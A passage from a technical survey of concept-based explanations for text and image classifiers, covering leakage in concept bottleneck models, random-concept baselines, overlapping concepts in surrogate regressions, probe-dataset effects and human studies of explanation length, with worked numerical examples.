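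Lockhart and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Its only concepts are "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", and the researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the pictures. Both concepts are therefore always false, so the model should only be able to guess. It was right 50.5% of the time with hard scores and 67.3% of the time with soft scores.

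The same thing could easily happen with reviews. A language model might give "the review praises the food" a score of 0.97 in an enthusiastic review and 0.80 in one that likes the food but complains about everything else. Both scores mean yes, but the difference between them reflects the tone of the whole review. A classifier that uses this difference is responding to tone, but its explanation attributes the effect to food.

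How the model learns its scores can make this worse. Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a bottleneck model. In independent training, the label classifier learns from the true concept answers. In sequential training, the concept scorer learns first, and the label classifier then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn together to minimise a weighted sum of the concept error and the label error. Joint training therefore favours lowering the food score from 0.80 to 0.60 in negative reviews if this reduces the weighted label error by more than it increases the weighted concept error. Such changes are most likely for concepts that are harder to learn than the label.

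Separate training removes this incentive, but it doesn't prevent leakage. The concept scorer in the cluster experiment was trained without labels, yet its scores contained the label because they preserved some of the arrangement of the points.

### The correction step in Concept Bottleneck LLMs

Sun and colleagues go further than joint training, since their system uses the label to set the concept scores it learns from. Each concept comes from the list that ChatGPT wrote for one of the labels. A step called Automatic Concept Correction uses this to change S, the similarity between a concept and a training text:

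- corrected score = S, if S is positive and the concept comes from the list for the text's own label
- corrected score = 0, otherwise

Sun and colleagues introduced the correction step because similarity scores are often wrong. A favourable review can get a high score for "unappetizing food" just because both are about food. The correction removes that error, but it also removes correct scores. In the Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, "overpriced" counts towards a negative rating. If that concept comes from the negative list, a favourable review that calls the place overpriced but worth it gets a corrected score of 0 for "overpriced".

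In an invented collection of 100 negative and 100 favourable reviews, 40 of the negative and 20 of the favourable ones complain about prices. With accurate scores, 40 of the 60 reviews with a positive score for the concept are negative, or 67%. After the correction, only the 40 negative reviews have a positive score, so what was a weak sign of a negative review now always indicates one.

The finished system classifies a new text without access to its label. It estimates the corrected scores from the text, and doing this well requires detecting whether the review is negative. Its score for "overpriced" is therefore closer to a score for "overpriced, in a negative review". The correction raised accuracy on all four collections to nearly or slightly above that of a RoBERTa model without a bottleneck.

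| Collection | Without correction | With correction | RoBERTa without a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News (AG News) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate concept scores. But scores that contain the label would produce the same improvement, and accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations.

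In the human evaluation, crowdworkers rated how well a concept's name matched its highest-scoring texts. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a system based on a language model's answers. Most of those texts probably have the concept's own label, so the ratings provide little evidence about how the system scores the concept in texts with a different label. Some of the matches are also loose. For "great chemistry between actors", the top five film reviews include "hayek is stunning as frida and a star-making project", which praises a single actor.

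In a more informative experiment, Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the trained system, which changed its predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) did describe something as overpriced, so the concept score evidently has a lot to do with price. In the other 564, either the second model missed a complaint about price or the score contained something else. It would help to know how often that model finds such complaints in negative reviews generally, because 79% is much weaker evidence if the usual rate is 60% than if it is 10%.

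The system's weights still correctly describe how it combines its scores, but a large weight for "overpriced" doesn't show that complaints about price in themselves lower the rating. A direct check would be to look at the "overpriced" scores of favourable reviews that complain about prices. If those scores are near zero, the system has learned to detect negative reviews that mention price.

### Birds that look like pizza

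De Santis and colleagues tested what happens when concept scores depend on the label, using pictures of 200 bird species rather than text. They examined VLG-CBM, which assigns each concept to particular species and then uses an object detector to look for the concept only in pictures of those species. They replaced every concept name with "bird" and a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza". Accuracy stayed close to that of the network without a bottleneck, about 77%, and one or two of these phrases were enough to explain a typical prediction.

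Suppose the system assigns "bird pizza" to the cardinal, and the detector mistakenly finds it in half of the cardinal pictures. Since only cardinal pictures are checked for it, every positive example is a cardinal. A network that learns to score "bird pizza" from these examples therefore learns to recognise cardinals. The explanation "cardinal, because bird pizza" then correctly describes the model's arithmetic but makes no sense as a reason for the label.

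When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every phrase in every picture, accuracy fell substantially for both the random phrases and the real concepts. The real concepts then did slightly better than the random phrases, as long as each prediction used only a few concepts. The original system's accuracy had therefore come largely from how it collected its annotations.

The correction in Concept Bottleneck LLMs has the same structure, because a concept can have a positive training score only in texts with its own label. The bird experiment gives good reason to suspect that random phrases would work well there too, but Sun and colleagues' similarity scores also vary within each label, which could preserve some of the concept's meaning. Running their system with random phrases on each label's list would show how much the concept names contribute, but they don't report doing this.

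### Why random scores work

Random concepts can also predict well when nobody uses the label to score them. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) computed each score by multiplying an image network's internal vector for a picture by random numbers. These scores have no meaning, but as their number grew, a classifier trained on them came close to the accuracy of the network without a bottleneck. Systems with the same number of named concepts did only slightly better.

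The reason is that enough random mixtures of a vector's entries determine the vector. Suppose a network represents a text by two numbers, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, and its output is a₁ − 2a₂ = 1. Two meaningless scores are

- "pizza" = 2a₁ + a₂ = 7
- "ladder" = a₁ − a₂ = 2

Adding the two scores gives 3a₁ = 9, so a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. The label classifier doesn't have to calculate these numbers, because weights of −1/3 for pizza and 5/3 for ladder give the right output directly: −7/3 + 10/3 = 1. The random scores re-describe the network's internal vector, in the sense used earlier for food, service and overall praise.

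Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but those entries tend to vary together. Suppose that all the vectors a lie in a subspace with m dimensions, so that a = Uz for a fixed table U and a short list of m numbers z. The scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a table of random numbers and σ is a function that can be reversed. If there are at least m scores, then

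a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c)

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by PU. A classifier that applies the network's original last layer to this reconstructed vector makes exactly the same predictions as the network. It needs m scores, which may be far fewer than the vector's entries.

This makes accuracy a poor test of concept names. Schmalwasser and colleagues demonstrate the problem with artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, in which shape, colour and texture determine the class. They trained concept scorers in several ways, then predicted the class from the scores twice, once with a classifier trained on those scores and once with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.03.

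| Source of the concept labels | Concepts scored correctly | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels, for pictures of a different kind | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| CLIP, an image and text model | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the learned classifier makes almost no mistakes, while the correct rule, applied to the same scores, does little better than guessing. The scores must therefore encode the class, but not in the way the concepts' names suggest. The average accuracy of the concept scores does not reveal this problem, since it is higher in the last row than in the row for CLIP. This is probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector that nearly always outputs "absent" is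 usually right. Grounding DINO did have trouble finding the concepts in these artificial pictures.

Schmalwasser and colleagues call this unfaithfulness and distinguish it from leakage, which can occur without it. In the first row, every concept score is on the correct side of the threshold, but according to one leakage measure, the learned classifier still used extra information in the scores.

The second row of the table is encouraging for anyone who uses a language model as a scorer. A quarter of the training labels were noisy, and the concept scorer still learned the right concepts. Random errors average out as long as they are unrelated to the network's internal features:

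average of (given label − true label) × feature = 0, for every concept and every feature

A network trained on a language model's answers can still learn to recognise praise for food if the model sometimes makes random mistakes, but systematic mistakes do not average out. If the model says a review praises the food whenever the review sounds enthusiastic, the network learns to recognise enthusiasm and labels it as praise for food.

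Both sets of random-vocabulary experiments use pictures, and neither paper repeats them on text. The reconstruction argument also applies to text, since text networks represent their input as a vector too. RoBERTa's base version uses 768 numbers per text, and the hundreds of concepts in each of Sun and colleagues' vocabularies may well be enough to preserve most of what matters for four or fourteen labels. Text Bottleneck Models use only a few three-valued scores, which leave much less room for reconstruction.

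If the analyst computes a surrogate's concept scores from the predictor's own internal vectors, the surrogate can have high fidelity even when the concept names are random. High fidelity is then no evidence that the predictor uses the named concepts. The analyst should also fit a surrogate on the same number of random scores and report both results.

Using fewer concepts also helps prevent leakage, because a handful of scores can't reconstruct a large vector. De Santis and colleagues therefore compare systems at the same number of contributing concepts, defined as the average number needed to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class score. In their own system, which takes its concepts from the image network's internal features, real names clearly beat random ones with three to five contributing concepts, but the difference largely disappeared with ten or more. But limiting the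 number of concepts also favours label proxies, so an analyst who shortens the explanation to prevent leakage needs to check that the remaining concept isn't a proxy such as "the reviewer is dissatisfied".

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the scores reveal about the label beyond what the true concepts reveal. With y for the label, c for the true concept answers and ĉ for the scores, this is

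I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the average uncertainty that remains about the label, measured in bits. To estimate the two terms, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts and the scores together, then compare the average log loss of their predictions. In the cluster experiment, the label is still 50:50 once the true concept is known, which is one bit of uncertainty. An accuracy of 85.6% from the soft scores means at most about 0.6 bits remain, so the leakage is at least 0.4 bits. Correct hard scores would have a leakage of zero.

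The formula also connects leakage to omitted concepts. If the true concepts determined the label completely, H(y | c) would be zero and there would be nothing left to leak. A short or badly chosen list leaves more of the label unexplained, so extra information hidden in the scores can lower the training loss further.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally fell when there was less leakage, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The true quantity cannot be negative, but a few estimates were, so small values deserve little trust.

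To apply the measure to a surrogate, an analyst can replace the label with the predictor's output. CEBaB would be a good dataset for trying this, but its human answers don't record how strong a remark is. "The food was fine" and "the best lobster of my life" both count as positive, and a graded score that separates them will probably help to predict the rating. That improvement would count as leakage under the measure, although a reader would expect a food score to reflect the strength of the praise.

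Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, look for leakage where it is easiest to recognise, in concepts that should say little about the label. They rank the concepts by how strongly the true answers correlate with the label, weakest first. Then they train a pair of linear classifiers on the first concept, another pair on the first two, and so on through the list. One classifier in each pair uses the learned scores and the other uses the true answers, and the gap is the difference in their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that takes both false alarms and misses into account. The result is

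LEAK = average of max(gap, 0) ÷ (1 − average F1 with true answers)

The division makes the highest possible value 1. If noise comes first on a list for restaurant reviews, and the noise scores predict the rating much better than the true noise answers do, the scores must contain information about something besides noise.

### The case for yes-or-no scores

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to the label classifier. This removed the leakage completely in the cluster experiment. BC-LLM also relies mostly on yes-or-no answers, and the loss in accuracy can be small. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained otherwise similar models on images with soft scores and with hard (yes-or-no) scores. Accuracy on birds was 67.5% with soft scores and 67.3% with hard ones. On a collection with 100 kinds of object, it was 39.3% with soft scores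 and 38.0% with hard ones.

Hard scores can leak too, though less, as Makonnen and colleagues point out. Suppose a language model answers yes to "does the review complain about the service?" for every furious review, including those that don't mention the service. The wrong answers then depend on the reviewer's anger, and a classifier can use them to predict the rating. Rounding scores to yes or no doesn't correct systematic errors, so people still need to check the answers, preferably on reviews where the concept and the label conflict.

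Rounding also discards uncertainty that can legitimately help predict the label. Lockhart and colleagues made a second set of clusters in which every point with one of the two labels has a concept that is impossible to determine. Soft scores, which preserve this uncertainty, gave an accuracy of 99.7%, while hard scores gave 51.9%. As a compromise, the researchers ran the concept scorer repeatedly with some of its neurons switched off at random, rounded each output and took the average. Accuracy on the second set rose to 95.2%, while on the original clusters it stayed at 49.7%, so the leakage had not returned.

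Asking a language model the same question many times and averaging its answers brings back the soft scores. If the model would say yes with a probability of 0.97 for one review and 0.80 for another, the averages approach 0.97 and 0.80. A safer choice is to allow "unclear" as a third answer with its own weight, so that a reader can see how much of the prediction depends on the scorer's uncertainty.

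## Long lists, overlapping concepts and the choice of texts

A language model can write hundreds of concepts in minutes, but adding them to reduce omitted-concept bias can make the weights unreliable, because a long list usually contains near-synonyms and concepts that the predictor ignores. The choice of texts also matters more with a long list, because a few texts can determine which of two similar concepts gets the weight.

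### Two concepts competing for one weight

Suppose a list contains both "the food is tasty" and "the meal is enjoyable", and each concept is scored +1 or −1 in 100 reviews. In 49 reviews, both scores are +1 and the predictor outputs 2. In another 49, both are −1 and it outputs −2. The scores differ only in the last two reviews. The food is tasty but the meal is not enjoyable in review A, and the reverse is true in review B.

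The table shows how the weights depend on the outputs for A and B. The sparse surrogate minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights.

| Output for A | Output for B | Least squares: tasty | Least squares: enjoyable | Sparse: tasty | Sparse: enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.90 |
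| 4 | −4 | 3 | −1 | 1.94 | 0 |

The other 98 reviews determine only the sum of the two least-squares weights, which is 2 in every row, and reviews A and B determine how that sum is split between the concepts. In the last row, the output might be 4 for A because the service was wonderful and −4 for B because it was awful. The concept of an enjoyable meal then gets a negative weight.

The sparse surrogate avoids the negative weight, but in three of the four rows it keeps only one of the two concepts, and which one depends on two reviews out of 100. If the two concepts had the same score in every review, any split of the total weight into two positive weights would have the same error and penalty, so the choice would depend on the software.

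Two reviews have so much influence because of a division by a small number. For scores with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, least squares gives

w₁ − w₂ = (a₁ − a₂) / (1 − r)

Here a is the average product of a concept's score and the output, and r is the correlation between the two concepts. In the table's second row, the averages are 2.00 and 1.92, and r is 0.96. Dividing the difference between the averages, 0.08, by 1 − r, which is 0.04, gives a difference of 2 between the weights.

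All four least-squares surrogates predict that the output rises by 4 if an editor makes the food tasty and the meal enjoyable. Their predictions differ only when one changes without the other. An analyst who can't edit the text to change just one can still report the pair's combined weight. The many versions of the smoking question in BC-LLM's samples should also be reported with a combined weight.

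Near-synonyms can also change the ranking of concepts. If the list contains five versions of "the food is good" and food's total weight of 2 is split equally among them, each gets 0.4. Service, with a weight of 1, then appears to be the most important concept.

### More concepts, less certain weights

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, separate the effect of overlap from that of sample size. With standardised scores, and leaving aside a further term that is zero under the usual textbook assumptions, the variance of a weight from one sample to another is

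(unexplained variance of the output ÷ number of texts) × 1/(1 − R²)

R² is the share of the concept's variation that the other listed concepts can reproduce. Statisticians call the last factor the variance inflation factor. For "tasty" in the example, R² is 0.92 and the factor is about 13, so the typical error in its weight is about 3.6 times what it would be without the overlap.

Adding a concept can therefore reduce the unexplained variance, but it can also increase the inflation factor of the concepts it resembles. Real lists leave some of the predictor's output unexplained, so there is error for overlap to inflate. If a list reproduced the output exactly, only perfect overlap would do harm.

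Sharma and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a model that predicts, from 81 features, the temperature below which a superconductor loses all electrical resistance. When they fitted it to samples of 810 materials, many weights varied between samples by as much as their average size. With samples of 16,200, the weights varied much less, and the model predicted new materials almost as well as those it was fitted to. But the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses, which measure nearly the same thing, still had weights of opposite sign. Likewise, a million reviews in the same proportions as the last row of the table would still give weights of 3 and −1.

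A common remedy is ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and so favours similar weights for similar concepts. In these data it made the weights more stable and removed most of the strange signs. However, Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can change drastically with the strength of the penalty while the predictions hardly change. As the penalty grows, each weight becomes proportional to the concept's own correlation with the output, regardless of which other concepts are on the list. The regression then attributes the influence of food to service, much as it would if food were missing from the list.

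Text scores can overlap just as much. *FakeSpotter* (2026), a misinformation detector, uses 19 features. Two of them have a correlation of 0.92 in short texts. One feature has a variance inflation factor of 78, so the standard error of its weight in an ordinary regression would be nearly nine times what it would be if the feature were uncorrelated with the others. The detector combines a sparse penalty with a ridge penalty, which makes its predictions more stable but can't separate the effects of features that vary together in the texts.

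Many systems try to remove near-synonyms before fitting anything. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), which deals with images, turns the concept names into vectors and drops any concept whose cosine similarity to an earlier one is above 0.9. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a set of filters, including one for near-synonyms, that reduced its lists from an average of 26.4 concepts per class to 17.5. Some repetition can remain even among the strongest concepts. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), the 25 strongest concepts for an image class typically fell into only 16 groups of related words, or nine without a component that adjusts each concept's contribution.

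Concept names don't reliably show how much their scores overlap. "The food is good" and "the service is good" mean different things, but their scores agreed in 950 of the 1,000 reviews in an earlier example. For the image study *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore compared the scores, going through 309 concepts and skipping any that correlated too strongly with one they had already chosen. Human annotations and learned scores gave very different correlations, so the researchers made a separate list for each.

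This complicates the finding that two of their explanations typically shared only one of the ten most important concepts in each. Some of the explanations came from different lists, so pruning may have caused part of the disagreement. Dropping a near-synonym also transfers its influence to the concept that stays. If an analyst drops "enjoyable" and keeps "tasty", readers need to know that the weight on "tasty" may reflect either concept.

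### Irrelevant concepts and U-ACE

A list can also contain concepts unrelated to the predictor, and with enough of them, some will fit its output by chance. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem and proposes U-ACE, a method for explaining image classifiers.

In their first result, one concept matches the output almost exactly and gets a weight of 1. The others are irrelevant, but random errors in how the system represents them give them weights that vary around zero, with a standard deviation of s for each concept. The chance that the relevant concept ranks first is

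Φ(1/s₂) × Φ(1/s₃) × … × Φ(1/s_K)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and K is the number of concepts. If every s is 0.5, each factor is 0.977. The relevant concept then ranks first 79% of the time with 10 irrelevant concepts, 32% with 50 and 10% with 100.

Piratla and colleagues present this as a result about ordinary least squares, but in their proof they ignore the overlap between the relevant concept and the irrelevant ones. If one concept matches the output exactly, fitting all the concepts together gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0, because that leaves no error. The formula instead describes weights fitted one concept at a time.

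A joint fit has a similar problem when the relevant concept's scores contain errors, as a language model's scores do, because irrelevant concepts can then fit some of the variation those scores leave unexplained. Suppose the output and all the scores have a standard deviation of 1, half the output's variation is unexplained, and 50 irrelevant concepts are unrelated to everything else. With 1,000 texts, the largest weight fitted to an irrelevant concept will usually be about 0.06. A concept with a true weight of 0.05 could easily rank below that irrelevant concept, though one with a true weight of 0.5 would not.

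The second result concerns a list with only two concepts, both almost irrelevant. Let u be the property that determines the output and v an unrelated property that the predictor ignores. The concept scores are

- c₁ = 0.02u + 0.98v
- c₂ = 0.01u + 0.99v

Least squares can still reproduce the output perfectly, because the large contributions of v cancel:

99c₁ − 98c₂ = (1.98 − 0.98)u + (97.02 − 97.02)v = u

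In general, if the overlaps with u are β₁ and β₂, the weights are (1 − β₂)/(β₁ − β₂) and −(1 − β₁)/(β₁ − β₂), so they grow in magnitude as the two concepts become more alike. For restaurant reviews, u might be the verdict on the food and v the length of the review, with "detailed" and "thorough" as the two concepts. The explanation would be that detail strongly raises the predictor's output and thoroughness strongly lowers it. As with the random "pizza" and "ladder" scores, the information in the scores has little to do with the concepts' names.

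This surrogate is also extremely fragile, since an error of 0.01 in the score for "detailed" changes its output by about 1. U-ACE prevents such weights by minimising the squared error plus a penalty proportional to

σ₁²w₁² + σ₂²w₂² + … + σ_K²w_K²

where σ is the estimated uncertainty of each concept's score. A large weight on an uncertain score is therefore expensive. The next table shows the effect on the two concepts if both have the same penalty and u and v each have a variance of 1.

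| Penalty per squared weight | Weight of c₁ | Weight of c₂ | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | −98 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 33.7 | −33.3 | 56% |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | −0.49 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0% |

The loss of fidelity is appropriate here, because a list with almost nothing about food shouldn't seem to explain a predictor that uses only information about food.

U-ACE estimates the uncertainty by getting concept scores from CLIP and checking how well the classifier's internal vectors can reproduce them. It applies a higher penalty when the match is worse. Piratla and colleagues tested this on classifiers that separate cars from planes, starting with 12 relevant concepts and then adding as many as 50 animal concepts. U-ACE continued to rank the relevant concepts highly, while two linear methods without uncertainty estimates got worse as the list grew.

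In another test, the classifier separated red and green pictures from blue and white ones. Every concept on the list covered one colour from each side, so none could help tell the two groups apart. A sparse linear fit still gave "red or blue" a weight of −75.4 and "blue or red" a weight of 21.9, although the two phrases mean the same thing. U-ACE gave them weights of 0.1 and 0.

On a scene classifier with about 730 concepts, U-ACE's importance rankings differed from those based on human annotations by an average of 0.09 in one picture collection and 0.11 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two linear methods differed by 0.16 to 0.20. But a stronger penalty reduced the differences for one of them to 0.12 and 0.11, so much of U-ACE's advantage may come from shrinking the weights rather than from estimating uncertainty. The uncertainty estimates are still useful to analysts who have no human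 annotations for choosing a penalty.

U-ACE assumes that errors in different concepts are unrelated, which is doubtful when a language model scores the texts. A model influenced by a reviewer's enthusiasm may overrate the food, service and ambiance together. U-ACE could also shrink the weight of a relevant concept that is hard to detect, such as sarcasm, while barely penalising an irrelevant one that is easy to detect, such as length. Asking the language model each question several times would not reveal its systematic errors.

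### The same predictor explained with different texts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) drew attention to the probe dataset, the examples that analysts use to fit an explanation. They explained one scene classifier with two collections of annotated pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. The table shows the top concepts for three scenes.

| Scene | ADE20k | Pascal |
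|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | Tree, hedge, land, path, pole | Tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The classifier was the same in both cases, so the differences come from the pictures and their annotations. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. A method that labels individual neurons also gave very different labels to about half of the 123 neurons examined.

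In text, how often a concept appears can have this effect by itself. Suppose a predictor subtracts 2 points for any complaint about waiting, and such complaints are unrelated to the other concepts but appear in 30% of one collection and 1% of another. With the sparse penalty used for "tasty" and "enjoyable", and complaints scored 1 or 0, waiting gets a weight of −1.5 in the first collection and 0 in the second. A reader of the second explanation might think the predictor ignores waiting, but the weight is 0 because complaints are so rare in that collection that a nonzero weight would reduce the error by less than the penalty it adds.

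Better concept scores would not solve this. When Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal, the importance rankings based on human annotations changed by an average of 0.41 between the collections. U-ACE's changed by only 0.19, but a method can be stable because it ignores real differences between collections.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the classifier's behaviour a probe dataset can capture. They retrained its last layer to imitate the original predictions, using the network's full internal vectors in place of concepts. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. A similar test on a bird classifier, using pictures like those in its training data, reached 89.3%. An analyst can run the same test on a text predictor before blaming the concept list for low fidelity.

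They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data. For text, this gives a better picture of ordinary use, but it also preserves any correlations that hide which concept the predictor uses. Reviews that rate food and service differently are more informative about how much weight the predictor gives each, even if such reviews are rare in practice.

Later studies support the warning about probe data. *CoProNN* (2024) found that generic concept pictures suited animal classes poorly, partly because the "striped" pictures showed animals, while the "dotted" ones showed clothing and materials or were computer drawings. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the concern to text models. It cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the "interpretability illusion", in which the same neuron seems to represent different things depending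 on which collection of texts researchers search for examples.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses correlations in the probe data. ICON divides the variation in a network's internal vectors among all the concepts and the label, and reports how much remains unexplained. If several concepts could account for the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes most.

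ICON was tested on a skin cancer classifier trained on pictures without a microscope lens. Adding the lens to more and more of the melanoma pictures in the probe data raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The usual method, which measures how well a simple classifier can detect each concept from the internal vectors, assigned it up to 12%.

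In simulated pictures, ICON's error stayed at about 0.20 as the list grew from 5 to 100 concepts, while the errors of all seven other methods rose to between 0.40 and 0.85. Rane and colleagues therefore advise analysts to include every concept they have annotated.

However, they acknowledge that variation shared between concepts can't be uniquely assigned to one of them, and that their rule for assigning it is a convention. For "tasty" and "enjoyable", the rule could assign nearly everything to one word, but that would not show that the predictor ignores the other. ICON's results are best treated as suggestions to check. In one case, they suggested that a network for detecting binge drinking from brain scans relied mainly on sex. When the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.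 ICON could also be used on a text model's internal vectors, but these tests were all on images and scans.

### Concepts that are harder than the label

An explanation such as "bathroom, because there is a bathtub" suggests that the classifier detects the bathtub first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this was plausible by training simple classifiers to detect the concepts from a network's internal vectors. Their accuracy measure adjusts for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. The gap was larger for birds, with 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

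One explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Bathroom scored 43.3%, while the concepts ranged from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door. A network seems unlikely to recognise bathrooms mainly by features it detects less reliably than the bathroom itself.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts, because the scene classifier was trained specifically to recognise scenes. Still, an analyst can apply the same test to text by training a simple classifier to detect each concept from the predictor's internal vectors. Passing the test doesn't prove that the predictor uses the concept. "The review praises the food" would probably pass. A concept that requires outside knowledge, such as whether a news story's claims are true, might well fail, even if a language model with access to a search engine could score it correctly.

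### How many concepts people can use

Few people would read a list of several hundred concepts, even if it produced reliable weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed them pictures with explanations of different lengths. Participants in the concept groups marked which listed concepts were present, saw the resulting scores for four scenes, and guessed which scene the classifier had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts. In the last column, a guess from the concept groups counts as correct if the concepts the participant marked gave the predicted scene the highest score.

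| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and made people miss more concepts, but the share of correct predictions hardly changed. Concepts also had little advantage over examples, especially given how widely individual results varied. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, where more concepts meant greater accuracy, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend therefore rests largely on what people preferred. They didn't test performance with longer lists, and they note that developers looking for faults might accept more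 complexity than these participants, who mostly knew little about machine learning.

The difficulty of spotting concepts may matter less for text explanations, because a language model can score the concepts and show the reader the results. But the reader still needs time to read and compare 32 contributions. Repeating the experiment with reviews would be worthwhile, especially to see whether people can predict how an edit would change the output.

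Short concept lists can make an explanation less faithful to the model, and so can simple scores. *UFO* limited its explanations to 16 or 32 concepts and compared yes-or-no scores with unrestricted graded ones. For a classifier that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, the average distance between the explanation's output and the classifier's was 4.20 with yes-or-no scores and 0.93 with graded ones. For 365 kinds of scene, the distances were 4.12 and 2.20. Some of the advantage of graded scores may come from leakage.

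Longer lists don't always help either. Kumar and Ahuja compared several methods that discover concepts in image classifiers. Four of them became only slightly more faithful, or less faithful, as the number of concepts rose. Adding a concept to a least-squares surrogate can't worsen its fit on a fixed set of texts, but the fit can get worse when a method discovers a new set of concepts for each list length.

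The evidence from text also favors short lists of concepts. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tried 10 to 50 concepts and found little difference in classification performance, but with more than 20, the concepts became less meaningful and less distinct. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a classifier using about 94 concepts sorted news articles with 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier that used 31,477 features. But 94 concepts is still about three times as many as most participants in the picture study were willing to read.

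An analyst can fit the surrogate with every plausible concept but show the reader only the largest contributions to a particular prediction, with near-synonyms grouped together. The display should also include the sum of the absolute contributions it leaves out. An ordinary sum can hide large contributions that cancel each other. For example, if two hidden concepts contribute +3.0 and −2.9, their ordinary sum is only 0.1.

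## Testing rival explanations of the same predictor

Suppose two analysts explain the same frozen predictor by fitting surrogate models that use different short lists of concepts. One analyst reports that a concept raises the rating and the other reports that it lowers the rating, yet both surrogates fit ordinary reviews equally well. To find out which is wrong, the analysts need edited reviews for which the surrogates predict different changes in the rating.

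### A comparison in five steps

1. Collect the predictor's outputs on one set of texts, and score those texts on both lists without showing the scorer the outputs or the true labels.
2. Fit both surrogates to these outputs in the same way, and compare their fidelity on texts left out of the fitting.
3. Look for concepts that are on both lists but differ in sign or rank.
4. Write edited texts for which the surrogates predict different changes, and score these texts on both lists too.
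5. Run the predictor on the original and edited texts, and compare the real changes with the predicted ones.

A linear surrogate's predicted change is

w₁[c₁(x′) − c₁(x)] + … + wₖ[cₖ(x′) − cₖ(x)]

The surrogate's predicted change is its output for the edited text minus its output for the original, so a surrogate that rates the original half a star too high can still predict the change correctly. The sum includes every listed concept because an edit aimed at one concept may change others.

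A difference in sign at step 3 is only a reason to look closer, because re-descriptions can differ in sign and still agree about every edit, as in the overall praise example. Running the predictor can't help choose between re-descriptions.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. One analyst lists food, value for money and "the staff apologised". The other lists food, "the customer had a long wait" and "the staff apologised". Food and value score +1 or −1, and the other concepts score 1 if present and 0 if not. The two surrogates are

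- 3.0 + 0.8 × food + 0.6 × value − 0.4 × apology
- 3.3 + 0.8 × food − 1.5 × wait + 0.5 × apology

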